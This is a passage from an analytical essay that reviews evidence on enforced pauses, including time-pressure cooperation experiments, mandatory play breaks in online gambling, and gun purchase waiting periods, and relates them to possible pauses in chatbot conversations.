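So far, slower decisions have mostly looked better or no different. A well-known experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, published in 2012, suggested they could be worse. Participants in groups of four decided anonymously how much money to contribute to a common project. Those told to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those told to wait longer. This suggested that people cooperate by instinct and become greedier on reflection, in which case a pause might make them less kind.

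*Registered replication report* (2017), led by Samantha Bouwmeester, combined 21 new runs of the experiment, with methods fixed in advance. When the researchers analysed only the participants who had obeyed the time instructions, as the original study had, the hurried group contributed 10.4 percentage points more, down from 15.3 in the original. But many people had missed the deadline, and when the researchers included them, time pressure had little or no effect, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported.

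Dropping people who miss a deadline can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose each group has 100 people. Fifty are quick deciders who contribute 70% of their money, and fifty are slow deciders who contribute 50%. Time limits change nobody's generosity, so both groups average 60%. Now suppose that all the quick deciders in the hurried group meet the deadline but only 10 of the slow ones do, and the researchers discard the other 40. The hurried group's average becomes

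(50·70 + 10·50)/60 = 66.7%

and time pressure appears to have made people more generous by almost seven points. All it has done is remove most of the slow deciders from one group. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and discarding people according to how they behaved afterwards undid that.

Keeping everyone in the analysis, including people who didn't hurry when told to, makes any effect of hurrying look smaller. If hurrying raised contributions by 10 points but only 60 of the 100 people hurried, the group's average would rise by only about 6. The replication is therefore better evidence about the effect of telling people to hurry than about the effect of hurrying. Still, the gap appears among people who followed the instruction and nearly disappears when everyone is included, which looks much more like selection than a real effect of time.

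Tests of pauses can make the same error if they study only the users who sit through the pause. Some users will leave a locked chat for another chatbot, and they may well be the angriest or most desperate. The remaining users will then look calmer even if the pause calmed nobody. In the 24-hour experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, about 7% of the responders with the unfair offer never returned to confirm their answer. The researchers avoided the error by counting them as sticking with their first decision.

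A pause also achieves less when people leave. In the cleaner comparison by Brownback and colleagues, shoppers who had to wait completed an average of 2.56 of four possible trips, while the others completed 3.04. The waiting shoppers spent more on fruit and vegetables per trip, $12.20 against $11.23, but multiplying by the number of trips gives about $31 for each waiting shopper and $34 for each of the others. Brownback and colleagues found no sign that dropping out was related to how much fruit and vegetables people usually bought, so it need not bias the comparison per trip. The shoppers who dropped out presumably kept buying food that nobody recorded. But the wait seems to have discouraged people from using a discount meant to help them, and spending per trip doesn't show that.

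### How far the laboratory results reach

For angry people, the laboratory evidence best supports a wait of around ten minutes with something else to do. The evidence for waiting a few seconds is much weaker, and waiting a whole day was not clearly better than waiting ten minutes. For impatient people who know what they are about to decide, waiting an hour seems to help. We don't know whether five minutes would help as much, because none of these experiments compared the two.

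The anger in these games was mild, because a stranger they would never meet had offered people a bad deal over a few euros. None of the experiments involved despair, craving or a quarrel with a former partner, so they provide almost no direct evidence about the conversations that worry people most. Higher stakes could make a pause more useful, since people have more to lose by acting rashly. But they would usually be more provoked too, and a stronger urge takes longer to fade.

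Some evidence from higher-stakes situations comes from Chicago, where a programme called Becoming a Man trained young people to slow down and think in tense moments. In randomised trials published in 2017, Sara Heller and colleagues found that it reduced arrests for violent crime while it was running. This is good evidence that slowing down can prevent serious harm. However, the participants learned to pause on their own, in situations where nobody could have imposed a delay, so the trials don't show whether a locked screen would have the same effect when it makes people wait without teaching them what to do with the time.

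The ultimatum game also ends after one offer and one answer. It can show whether a pause prevents a single act of revenge, but the proposer never replies, so the conflict can't escalate. Testing whether breaks interrupt a harmful sequence requires an activity such as online gambling, which people keep returning to and where real losses mount as they continue.

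## Do forced breaks reduce gambling losses?

Online gambling is more like a long conversation with a chatbot than any other activity in which researchers have tested forced breaks. Each round lasts seconds, nothing in the game marks a good moment to stop, and the company running it can time every action and lock the account. *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (Parke, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019) cites an argument that fast, continuous games are risky because they combine unpredictable rewards with a lack of natural breaks.

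Some players become so absorbed that they lose track of time and money, a state psychologists call dissociation and many gamblers call "the zone". *Interrupting Dissociation of Players through Real-Time Digital Tasks during Online Gambling* (Kiyak, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in which gamblers spoke of feeling "mentally detached" or of wanting to "slip in a bubble bath". It also cites a theory that people with addictions use this state as relief from overwhelming feelings. One of the main arguments for forced breaks is that they end this state, though doing so also takes away the relief.

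The comparison is imperfect because staying longer at a slot machine costs the average player money, whereas staying longer with a chatbot may do no harm, or some good. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user has typed, while a slot machine's results are unrelated to the player's mood. Gambling is easier to study in one respect, because much of the harm is lost money, which companies record to the penny. Surprisingly, the main studies of forced breaks report little about how much money the breaks saved.

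### Craving and the return to play

In the first experiment, in 2015, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The breaks included no message about gambling. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports that craving to gamble was highest after the eight-minute break and lowest with no break, the opposite of what the decay model predicts. Dissociation did not differ between the groups.

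But the students were playing a simulation without real money, and 15 minutes may be too short to become absorbed in the game. Someone who craves more play can also leave to do something else, which a student in a laboratory presumably could not do. To find out whether breaks backfire, researchers had to observe real gamblers returning to play after a break.

Researchers can follow gamblers from one session to the next in Norway because the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, requires every customer to have a personal account. Its video lottery terminals, a type of slot machine, used to end a session after an hour and lock the player out for 90 seconds. *The Effects of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) examined 218,523 sessions by 7,190 players and compared the interrupted sessions with similar ones that had not triggered a break. The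 break had no significant effect on the amount staked in the next session or on that session's length. Players spent more in the 24 hours after a forced break, but Auer and colleagues attribute this to heavier gamblers being more likely to trigger one.

The comparison is weak in any case. Everyone who played for an hour got the break, so the comparison sessions were ones that players had chosen to end just before the hour was up. Their behavior is poor evidence of what players who kept going would have done without a break.

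The 2021 study by Hopfgartner and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning players to different breaks at random. Between 17 April and 21 May 2020, 21,129 customers of Norsk Tipping's website triggered 156,989 breaks by playing for an hour without stopping. About 60% of the players kept the existing 90-second break. The others got a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with a button for logging out, and some of them also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. Players could not avoid the break by opening a second session on another device.

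Hopfgartner and colleagues measured how long players stayed away after the break ended, and how much they bet in the hour after returning compared with the hour before the break.

| Break | Time until the next bet, after the break ended (median) | A quarter of the time, players stayed away at least | Change in amount bet (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19.2% |
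| 90 seconds with spending feedback | 0.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes | −20.0% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19.1% |
| 5 minutes with spending feedback | 1.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes | −19.6% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17.3% |
| 15 minutes with spending feedback | 6.7 minutes | 45.5 minutes | −19.6% |

Players didn't hurry back after longer breaks or bet more when they returned, which suggests that longer breaks didn't build up craving. This is much better evidence than the blackjack experiment, at least about what gamblers do, though nobody asked these players how they felt.

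Hopfgartner and colleagues conclude that the 15-minute break led to a disproportionately long voluntary pause, but the medians don't really support that. The median extra time away was 40% of the break's length after 90 seconds, 32% after 5 minutes and 43% after 15 minutes, which is close to proportional. The conclusion has more support among the quarter of players who took longest to return. Their extra time away was at least twice the length of the 90-second break, 1.8 times that of the 5-minute break and 2.7 times that of the 15-minute break.

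One simple explanation is that people watch a 90-second countdown but leave the screen during a 15-minute one, then come back a bit late. That would still be useful, but it would not mean that they had reconsidered their gambling.

### What a longer absence does to losses

Bets after the break were about a fifth lower than before it. IAGR's *Research review*, a summary of evidence for an international association of gambling regulators, says this suggests that breaks may reduce excessive wagering. The evidence is weak because every group had a break of some length, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one. The break also followed an hour of non-stop play. As Hopfgartner and colleagues point out, such an hour is likely to be more intense than the play after it, so bets would probably have fallen anyway.

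The experiment shows that a longer break keeps people away for longer. The median player was away for 21.5 minutes with the 15-minute break, compared with 2.1 minutes with the 90-second break and the same log-out button. Of the extra 19.4 minutes, the company imposed 13.5 and the player added about 6. A player who always goes to bed at midnight would have about 19 fewer minutes in which to lose money, but one who stops only when the money runs out may lose just as much.

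For the heaviest players, forced breaks may often delay losses without reducing them much. Norsk Tipping did not let anyone lose more than NOK 10,000 (about $1,000) a month on online casino games, bingo and scratch cards. The number of forced breaks jumped on 1 May, and Hopfgartner and colleagues attribute this partly to heavy gamblers returning after their monthly limits reset. A break on 1 May saves such a player little if they still reach the limit by 10 May.

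In a follow-up paper, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) split 12,510 of the players by how quickly they had resumed after breaks before the experiment. The "hurried" half typically waited about ten seconds after a break ended, and the "unhurried" half about 84 seconds. The 15-minute break increased this wait by 1,863% for hurried players and 966% for unhurried players, and the researchers concluded that hurried players benefited more. But the unhurried players' wait grew by more minutes, because applying these increases to the typical waits gives about fifteen minutes for them and a little over three for the hurried players, who seemed keenest to return to the game.

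The company gave a log-out button to some players at random, and its presence alone lengthened the extra pause by 24%. Players used the button more during longer breaks, and those who used it stayed away longest. That last difference is weak evidence of the button's effect, because someone who logs out has usually decided to stop already. An easy way to leave seems simple to add to any break.

Most of the effect disappeared when everyone went back to 90-second breaks, which suggests that forced breaks do little to change behaviour after they end. Only players who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks still paused for noticeably longer, by 60% to 66%. Those players had also played far more than the rest, so their results are a poor guide to how repeated breaks would affect an ordinary player.

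### Norway's fifteen-minute rule

Norsk Tipping adopted the longer break anyway. In *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges* (Sletten, 2021), the company announced that it was extending a package of temporary measures from the previous December. The package raised the compulsory break from 90 seconds to 15 minutes for online casino games, bingo and scratch cards. It also cut the daily loss limit from NOK 4,000 to NOK 2,000 and the monthly limit from NOK 10,000 to NOK 7,500, lowered the maximum bet in some games, and stopped direct marketing to customers aged 18 to 25. Bjørn Helge Hoffmann, the company's head of responsible gambling, said the pandemic and an unusual December made it hard to isolate the effect of the measures. Even in a more normal year, it would be hard to attribute a fall in losses to the break, because the package also halved the daily loss limit.

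*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of the field, found four studies of forced breaks, none of which evaluated the Norwegian change.

The company is now legally required to enforce the 15-minute break in its KongKasino games, but this is difficult even where a computer logs every bet. In August 2025, a customer played for nearly two hours without being stopped. According to Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), an order by Norway's gambling regulator, the customer was in a bonus round when the hour ended. The system did not count bonus rounds as play, so it registered the 43-minute round as a break.

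Norsk Tipping removed the two games with that fault but argued that the law did not define "an hour's play". It compared the problem to its online Christmas calendar, which customers open over 24 days. Lotteritilsynet replied that hardly anyone thinks they are gambling continuously for those 24 days, and that the rule is meant to give players a real break. It gave the company until 15 November 2026 to fix the problem or face a fine of NOK 15,000 a day after that. It also accepted that interrupting a player in the middle of a bonus round is undesirable. A chatbot company would have to settle similar questions, such as whether someone who spends 15 minutes reading a long reply has taken a break.

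### An hour's break after ten deposits

The most impressive figures come from a longer break in Britain. In August 2021, the online casino operator Skillonnet began locking customers out for 60 minutes when they made their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days after the change with 27 earlier days. It covered 2,021 players, who reached ten deposits in a day a total of 2,994 times.

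Players made an eleventh deposit on 73% of these occasions before the change and 32% after it. The share who placed another bet that day fell from 99.9% to 55%. From these differences, Auer and Griffiths conclude that the break caused 41% of players to stop depositing and 44.9% to stop betting for the rest of the day.

Those effects are large, and the break probably caused some of the drop. But the players were not randomly assigned, so anything else that changed between July and September could also have contributed. Auer and Griffiths found no significant difference between the two periods in players' age, sex or losses earlier that day. The number of times players reached ten deposits rose from 1,461 to 1,533, so the prospect of a lockout does not seem to have deterred them from reaching the limit.

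The study's definition of a day also exaggerates the effect. Each day ended at midnight, and the lockout began at the tenth deposit, so anyone who made that deposit after 11 pm could not play again that day. They counted as having stopped even if they were playing again at 12.15 am. The paper does not report how often this happened.

The 99.9% is less remarkable than it looks, because someone who has just put money into a casino account is about to bet with it. After the change, that person had to wait an hour with the money still in the account. Players were more likely to bet the next day than before the rule (71% against 66%) but no more likely to make a deposit, perhaps because some came back for money they had left behind. Three weeks later, players who had been through a break deposited, bet and played about as much as comparable players in the earlier period.

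All of this evidence concerns unusually heavy gamblers. Ten deposits in a day often means repeatedly running out of money and topping up, so a lockout at that point may be well worth having. But we can infer little from this evidence about interrupting everyone who has been online for an hour. The study also counted how many people stopped but did not estimate how much money the break saved them.

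Another reason for caution about nearly all the evidence from real gamblers is who produced it and who supplied the data. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* notes that most studies of this kind involve the same collaboration, between Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths. The later papers list Auer's affiliation as a private company, neccton, and gambling operators supplied the data. Hopfgartner and colleagues state that their data are commercially sensitive and not public. This does not make the findings wrong, and the null results suggest that the researchers were not simply promoting the industry. But outsiders cannot check total losses per player, the most basic figure missing from the studies, although the operators must have it.

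### Giving players something to read or do

The Norwegian experiment directly tested whether a break needs a message to work, which is one possible lesson of the blackjack experiment. Telling players what they had spent made no significant difference to how long they stayed away and almost none to their later bets. The one exception was after the 15-minute break, when bets fell slightly more with the message (19.6% against 17.3%), but this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

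This surprised Hopfgartner and colleagues, since earlier studies had found that personalised feedback reduced gambling. *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (2019), a laboratory pilot with 45 casual gamblers, found that messages stating how much players had lost reduced their later bets at roulette. But the players were betting play money, which is easier to give up. Norsk Tipping's customers may also have ignored the figures because they had already been seeing a similar pop-up for some time, or they may have known roughly how much they were losing.

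Messages without an enforced pause have even less effect. Auer and Griffiths describe an earlier study of about 50,000 online gamblers in which a simple pop-up appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. Fewer than 1% stopped playing. A rewritten message that included information about how other people gambled and advice on setting limits more than doubled that share, but it was still under 2%. A more recent paper, *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, tested videos and quizzes that corrected common mistaken beliefs about gambling. Neither changed how much people gambled compared with a control group.

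Interruptions that demand a response might work better than ones people can ignore. Kiyak and colleagues randomly divided 50 people into five groups and had them play an online slot machine for 15 minutes. Four of the groups got interruptions after 5 and 10 minutes. One group had to count shapes of a certain colour, and another had to answer questions about their gambling, such as how much time and money they had spent. A third got information about gambling, and a fourth got an ordinary "play responsibly"-style pop-up.

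Afterwards everyone rated how dissociated they had felt, on a scale from 0 to 25. The average was 11.7 both with no interruption and with the ordinary pop-up, 9.7 with the information, 6.6 with the questions and 1.3 with the counting task. The tasks were short, and people took 14 seconds on average to respond to the first interruption. Counting shapes taught them nothing about gambling, so it probably worked by breaking their concentration. One participant said of the time limits in other apps that "I can easily ignore them by swiping", and people may ignore chatbot break reminders in the same way.

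Each group had ten people, so these averages are rough. People who have just been asked to check the clock are also likely to deny having lost track of time, even if nothing else has changed. Kiyak and colleagues excluded people with gambling problems for ethical reasons, and they did not measure spending.

Parke and colleagues did measure whether people kept playing. They gave 74 experienced gamblers £40 to bet on a fast card game at 50p a round, and let them keep what was left. The results were secretly fixed so that players had £30 after 100 rounds and lost every round from then on. After the 100th round, one group continued without a break, a second faced a screen that read "Freeze" for three minutes, and a third spent three minutes pressing a red die as fast as possible except when a bell rang. The bell was meant to get people into the habit of holding back.

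Both breaks made people slower to place their next bet, and the game with the bell did so more. But players had typically taken less than a quarter of a second to bet again before the break, so a somewhat longer gap still gave them little time to reconsider their finances. The number of losing bets they placed before giving up matters more. It averaged 21.7 with no break, 17.3 after the empty break and 21.5 after the game with the bell. The game therefore showed no advantage over the empty break, though chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.67).

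Parke and colleagues suggest that the breaks had little to improve because their participants did not have gambling problems and were able to stop fairly soon anyway. Even so, participants slowed down after the breaks but lost about as much money, which is a reason not to judge a pause by how thoughtful people look afterwards.

### Slowing down every round

A regulator can also add a short delay to every round instead of a long one every hour. Since October 2021, *RTS 14 responsible product design*, part of the British Gambling Commission's technical rules, has required at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slot game and the next. Under the Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*, other casino games must take at least 5 seconds, except poker played between customers.

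These delays are far too short for a craving to fade, but they can still limit losses by slowing play. A minimum of 2.5 seconds per game allows at most 1,440 games an hour, and a minimum of 5 seconds allows 720. If a player bets £1 on each game and the house keeps an average of 4%, a figure chosen for illustration, their expected loss is at most £57.60 an hour at the first speed and £28.80 at the second. The saving disappears if the player responds by doubling their stakes or playing for twice as long.

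Slower play may also help people restrain themselves. In Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020), 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back a response whenever a certain colour appeared, and they did this less well when the game was faster. Parke and colleagues cite another experiment in which a five-second delay after each bet made people stop sooner when they were losing. The review *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* found inconsistent results for behaviour, but faster games were generally associated with more bets and more difficulty stopping.

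The British slot rules seem to have had some of the intended effect. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) reported some evidence of less intense play and no increase in stakes in response to the speed limit. The share of bets at the highest stakes fell, as did the share of sessions lasting more than an hour, while more people played slots overall. This counts against the worry that players compensate for slower games by betting more or playing longer.

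It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the 2.5 seconds, because the regulator introduced other rules on the same date. It banned autoplay, which places bets without the player pressing anything, and sounds that celebrate a "win" smaller than the stake. It also made operators display each session's losses and duration. There was no comparison group of slot players under the old rules. According to Lewis Silkin's *A prime slot* (2023), the regulator conceded that linking longer-term changes to the new rules would become increasingly difficult.

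Respondents to the proposed five-second rule objected that the slot limit had not been thoroughly evaluated and that players might bet more or stay longer (Gambling Commission, *Proposal 2 speed of play*), but the Commission went ahead with the rule. A broader official evaluation of recent British gambling reforms is under way, and the minister Ian Murray said in *Gambling* (2026) that its findings would appear later in 2026.

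### Do players just go elsewhere?

Nearly all these measurements cover only one company's website. If a Norwegian player spends a 15-minute break on a foreign casino site and stays there for another half hour, Norsk Tipping's records count all of that time as a break from gambling. Part of the apparent effect of the longer breaks could therefore be players gambling elsewhere.

Players can gamble with other operators. *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players* (2023) puts Norsk Tipping's share of the online casino market at about 60%. According to IAGR's summary, the company chose 15-minute breaks partly to get the best preventive effect with the least risk of driving people to operators with weaker protections. About 97% of players in every group were still active after the experiment, which suggests that longer breaks did not make people leave for good. This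 figure doesn't show whether they gambled elsewhere during the break, because someone with accounts at two operators would count as active at both.

In Britain, it is unclear whether the break drove customers away. Auer and Griffiths report in their results section that 163 of 333 players who had an hour-long break early on (48.9%) were still betting in the final week, compared with 124 of 301 comparable players before the rule (41.2%). On those numbers, the break did not drive customers away, but in their discussion they swap the two percentages and conclude that it did.

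To settle whether forced breaks reduce gambling losses, researchers would need bank records or data from several operators to add up each person's losses everywhere they gamble. Studies of chatbots would also need data from several services, because users can switch between chatbots even more easily.

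## Do waiting periods for guns save lives?

The gambling studies had no way to track what players did at other casinos. Substitution is less of a problem in gun research, because American death records cover every death in a state, whatever the method and wherever the person bought the weapon. If a delay only leads people to use another shop or another method, total deaths will not fall.

In January 2024, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six American states and the District of Columbia made buyers wait to collect any gun, and four states did so for certain types, such as handguns. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some states instead require a permit to buy a gun, which also takes time to get.

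*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) describes three ways in which the delay could save lives. Rage or a suicidal impulse may pass before the buyer gets the gun. Someone who wants to hurt another person may lose the opportunity. And people with a passing motive may not bother to order a gun. The delay could also save lives by giving the police more time to check the buyer's record, which doesn't depend on the buyer cooling off.

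### Comparing states that changed their laws

Nobody has assigned waiting periods to states at random, so the main studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun deaths in one state fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people after it adopts a waiting period. A stronger economy might have caused the drop. But if deaths fell from 9 to 8 over the same years in states that kept their old laws, researchers attribute only the extra drop of one death per 100,000 to the waiting period.

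This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the change in the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

Luca and colleagues collected every change to state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. Their model, slightly simplified, is

ln(r) = state + year + β·W + γ·B + controls

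where r is the number of deaths per 100,000 adults, W is 1 when a state has a handgun waiting period and 0 otherwise, and B does the same for background checks by gun dealers. The state term absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year term absorbs changes that affect the whole country. The controls include poverty, income, age and alcohol consumption.

For gun homicides, β was −0.186, which means 17% fewer gun homicides (exp(−0.186) ≈ 0.83), or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 28% for this reduction. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on the controls.

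Luca and colleagues then tested whether deaths were already changing differently in states that adopted waiting periods, by giving each state its own straight-line trend. With the full set of controls, the fall in gun homicides shrank to 12% but remained statistically significant. The fall in gun suicides shrank from 7% to about 1%, and suicides by other methods rose by about 5%, so in this analysis waiting periods did not reduce suicide overall.

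Other checks in the same paper support the suicide result more strongly than the homicide result. The main estimates give more weight to states with more people. When every state counts equally, gun suicides still fall by 4% to 7%, but gun homicides fall by only 3% to 6%, a drop that could easily be chance. Luca and colleagues infer that waiting periods work better in large states, but something else may have been reducing homicide in a few large states when their laws changed. Leaving out any single state did not reverse the result, though Pennsylvania and Florida contributed noticeably to it.

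The timing of the declines is also stronger evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides than that they reduce gun homicides. Gun suicides were flat in the two years before a state adopted a waiting period and about 8% lower the year after. Gun homicides were already 4% lower two years before adoption and 7% lower one year before, then 10% lower in the year of adoption and 16% lower the year after. The homicide figures from before adoption are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only after adoption, but a decline that began before the law would produce much the same pattern.

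### Two studies of the Brady Act

States may change their own gun laws in response to trends in violence. The Brady Act, a federal law, gives a better test because it forced many states to change at once. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. An instant national check then replaced the wait. States that already had strict enough laws were exempt.

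Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates*, compared the 32 states affected by the Brady Act with the other 18 and the District of Columbia. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how adult homicide rates changed. Among people aged 55 and over, gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6%, in the affected states relative to the others.

Luca and colleagues revisited the same law and found 17% fewer gun homicides. The table compares the two analyses, with both sets of results converted from logarithms to percentages. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and Ludwig and Cook's percentages cover all 32 states.

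| | Ludwig and Cook | Luca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States with a new or longer wait | 27 | 19, five of them for only part of the period |
| Years | 1990–93 against 1994–97 | 1990–98 |
| Controls | Age, race, poverty, income, urban population, alcohol | The same, plus whether dealers had to run background checks |
| Adult gun homicides | −10% (−28% to +12%) | −17% (−27% to −5%) |
| Adult gun suicides | −9% (−20% to +4%) | −6% (−10% to −2%) |

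The biggest disagreement is about which states the law changed. Luca and colleagues removed eight of Ludwig and Cook's 27 states, including Tennessee, which already had a fifteen-day wait. They counted Idaho as having a waiting period only from February to May 1994, because it introduced instant checks after that. Including states where nothing changed makes any real effect look smaller. If a waiting period cuts gun homicides by 17%, but 8 of 27 equally large states did not gain one, the average fall across all 27 will be 12%.

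Some of these choices are debatable. Pennsylvania already had a two-day wait, so Luca and colleagues treat it as unchanged. Ludwig and Cook count it among the states where the wait got longer, which is reasonable if going from two days to five makes a difference.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Ludwig and Cook's interval for gun homicides includes a 17% fall, so their study did not detect an effect but could not rule out a large one. Their preferred estimate, which used death rates instead of their logarithms, was a fall of 0.12 per 100,000, with an interval from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88. The average gun homicide rate at the time was about 6 per 100,000, so a 17% fall would be about 1 per 100,000, which is also within that interval.

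The homicide result of Luca and colleagues in this period also depends on modelling choices. The fall in gun homicides was 16% and statistically significant with the adjustment for background checks, but 10% and not significant without it. The full model showed a fall of less than 2% when every state counted equally.

Ludwig and Cook looked separately at people aged 55 and over because suicide was more common in that group and gun ownership less common, so more of those at risk would have had to buy a gun. In this group, gun suicides fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in the 27 states with a new or longer wait, but by only 0.17 in the five states that changed background checks alone. This suggests that the delay caused the difference, but five states are too few to be sure, since their confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.09 to a rise of 0.75.

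### What later studies add

Griffin Edwards and colleagues studied changes in state laws on handgun purchase delays from 1990 to 2013. As Medical Xpress (2018) reported, they found substantially fewer gun suicides with a delay in place, no matching increase in other suicides, and no effect on homicide. They estimated that a delay in the 32 states without one could save about 600 lives a year.

Christoph Koenig and David Schindler looked more directly at impulse buying. Americans rushed to buy guns in late 2012, after Barack Obama's re-election and the school shooting at Sandy Hook. Handgun sales rose less in states where buyers had to wait, and homicide rates there were a few per cent lower over the same months than in states with instant access. A wait of a few days shouldn't matter much to someone who wants to own a gun for decades, so the smaller rise in sales suggests that many buyers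 were acting on impulse, though some may have been put off by having to make a second trip.

The least encouraging results come from *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), which estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each took effect. For waiting periods, the best estimates were 2% fewer gun suicides (95% interval from 9% fewer to 6% more) and 1% fewer gun homicides (13% fewer to 14% more). These intervals include a moderate effect on suicide but not a 17% fall in gun homicides.

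Newer studies of suicide have mostly found larger effects. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) describes a study that associated waiting periods with a 13% lower rate of gun suicide. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, a working paper by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), estimated a 12% fall and found no evidence that people switched to other methods. It also reports falls of 37% among white people and 40% among people over 55. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 12%. White people account for most gun suicides in the United States, so a 37% fall among them should reduce the total by much more than 12%, unless gun suicides among everyone else rose sharply.

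Arnold and Priestley used deaths by county, which let them examine whether buyers switched between shops. They found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Some people who lived closer seem to have crossed the state line to buy a gun immediately.

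RAND, an American research organisation, has graded this literature for a decade. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND's latest review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. The two moderate ratings match those in RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), although the review has grown from 67 studies of all kinds of gun policy in its first edition to 207 in its latest (RAND, 2026).

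"Moderate" is one grade below the highest, "supportive", which normally requires at least three studies that found effects in the same direction and at least two independent sets of data. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* warns that the grades compare gun policies with one another and do not measure absolute confidence. It describes research on gun policy as very limited compared with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Oddly, the evidence on total homicides also rates higher than the evidence on gun homicides, though a delay in getting a gun should mainly affect killings with guns. The difference may come from which outcomes researchers happened to report.

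Waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides, perhaps by 2% to 13%. The effect on homicide is much less certain. The studies analyse many of the same law changes in the same states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Whom can a waiting period delay?

Supporters of waiting periods often argue that suicidal crises are brief. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide on that occasion and making the attempt. The study shows how quickly some people act, but it relies on survivors' memories and does not show how long the danger lasts if something stops them.

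The finding is also an imperfect fit for waiting periods. Someone who acts within ten minutes has no time to visit a gun shop, so a waiting period could help only if it had discouraged them from buying a gun earlier. The delay itself can help only people whose determination lasts long enough to choose and pay for a gun but fades during the days that follow. There may be many such people, but we cannot estimate their number from a study of ten-minute crises.

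A waiting period does not delay access to a gun for people who already have one at home. This limits its effect and makes it hard to believe Luca and colleagues' estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 17%, or about one in six. Ludwig and Cook also report that about 40% of gun transfers took place outside licensed dealers, and that these transfers supplied most of the guns that criminals and juveniles obtained. For the estimate to be right, either a large share of killings must have depended on a handgun recently bought from a dealer, or the delay must have reduced gun ownership enough to prevent later killings.

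Dealers in states with lax laws supplied many of the guns used in crimes in other states. If the Brady Act reduced that flow, it could also have lowered homicide in the comparison states, and Ludwig and Cook's method would have missed that part of the benefit.

Some people who can't get a gun quickly may turn to another method of suicide. In Ludwig and Cook's older group, gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 while other suicides rose by 0.38, offsetting about two-fifths of the fall. Chance could explain both that rise and the remaining fall of 0.54 in total suicides. Arnold and Priestley's figures imply less switching. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that guns accounted for 53% of American suicides in 2020. At that share, a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce total suicides by about 2.7% if nobody switched methods. Arnold and Priestley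 found a 2% fall in the total, which is close given the rounding.

Switching to another method cancels only part of the benefit, because suicide attempts with guns are more often fatal than those by other common methods. Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in homicides by other means.

That leaves background checks, which often came in the same law as the waiting period. Luca and colleagues count 19 states where the Brady Act introduced both at once and eight where it introduced only the checks. Their estimate of the delay's effect in those years depends heavily on comparing these groups, and nobody chose which states went into which group. Ludwig and Cook give some reason to think that refusing buyers had little effect by itself. They applied the results of a Californian study of people with criminal records to the 44,000 applicants refused a handgun in the affected states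 in 1996, and predicted only eight fewer homicides.

Background checks are a weaker explanation for the fall in suicides, because most people at risk of suicide would presumably pass one. If the suicide estimates are right, most of the fall probably comes from the delay.

### The court challenges

New Mexico introduced a seven-day wait for gun purchases in 2024, with exceptions for police officers, people with concealed-carry permits and sales to close relatives. Two residents, backed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), sued the day it took effect. Lohmann (2026), in *Federal judge rules against New Mexico's 7-day waiting period for gun purchases*, reports that both had passed background checks quickly but still had to wait.

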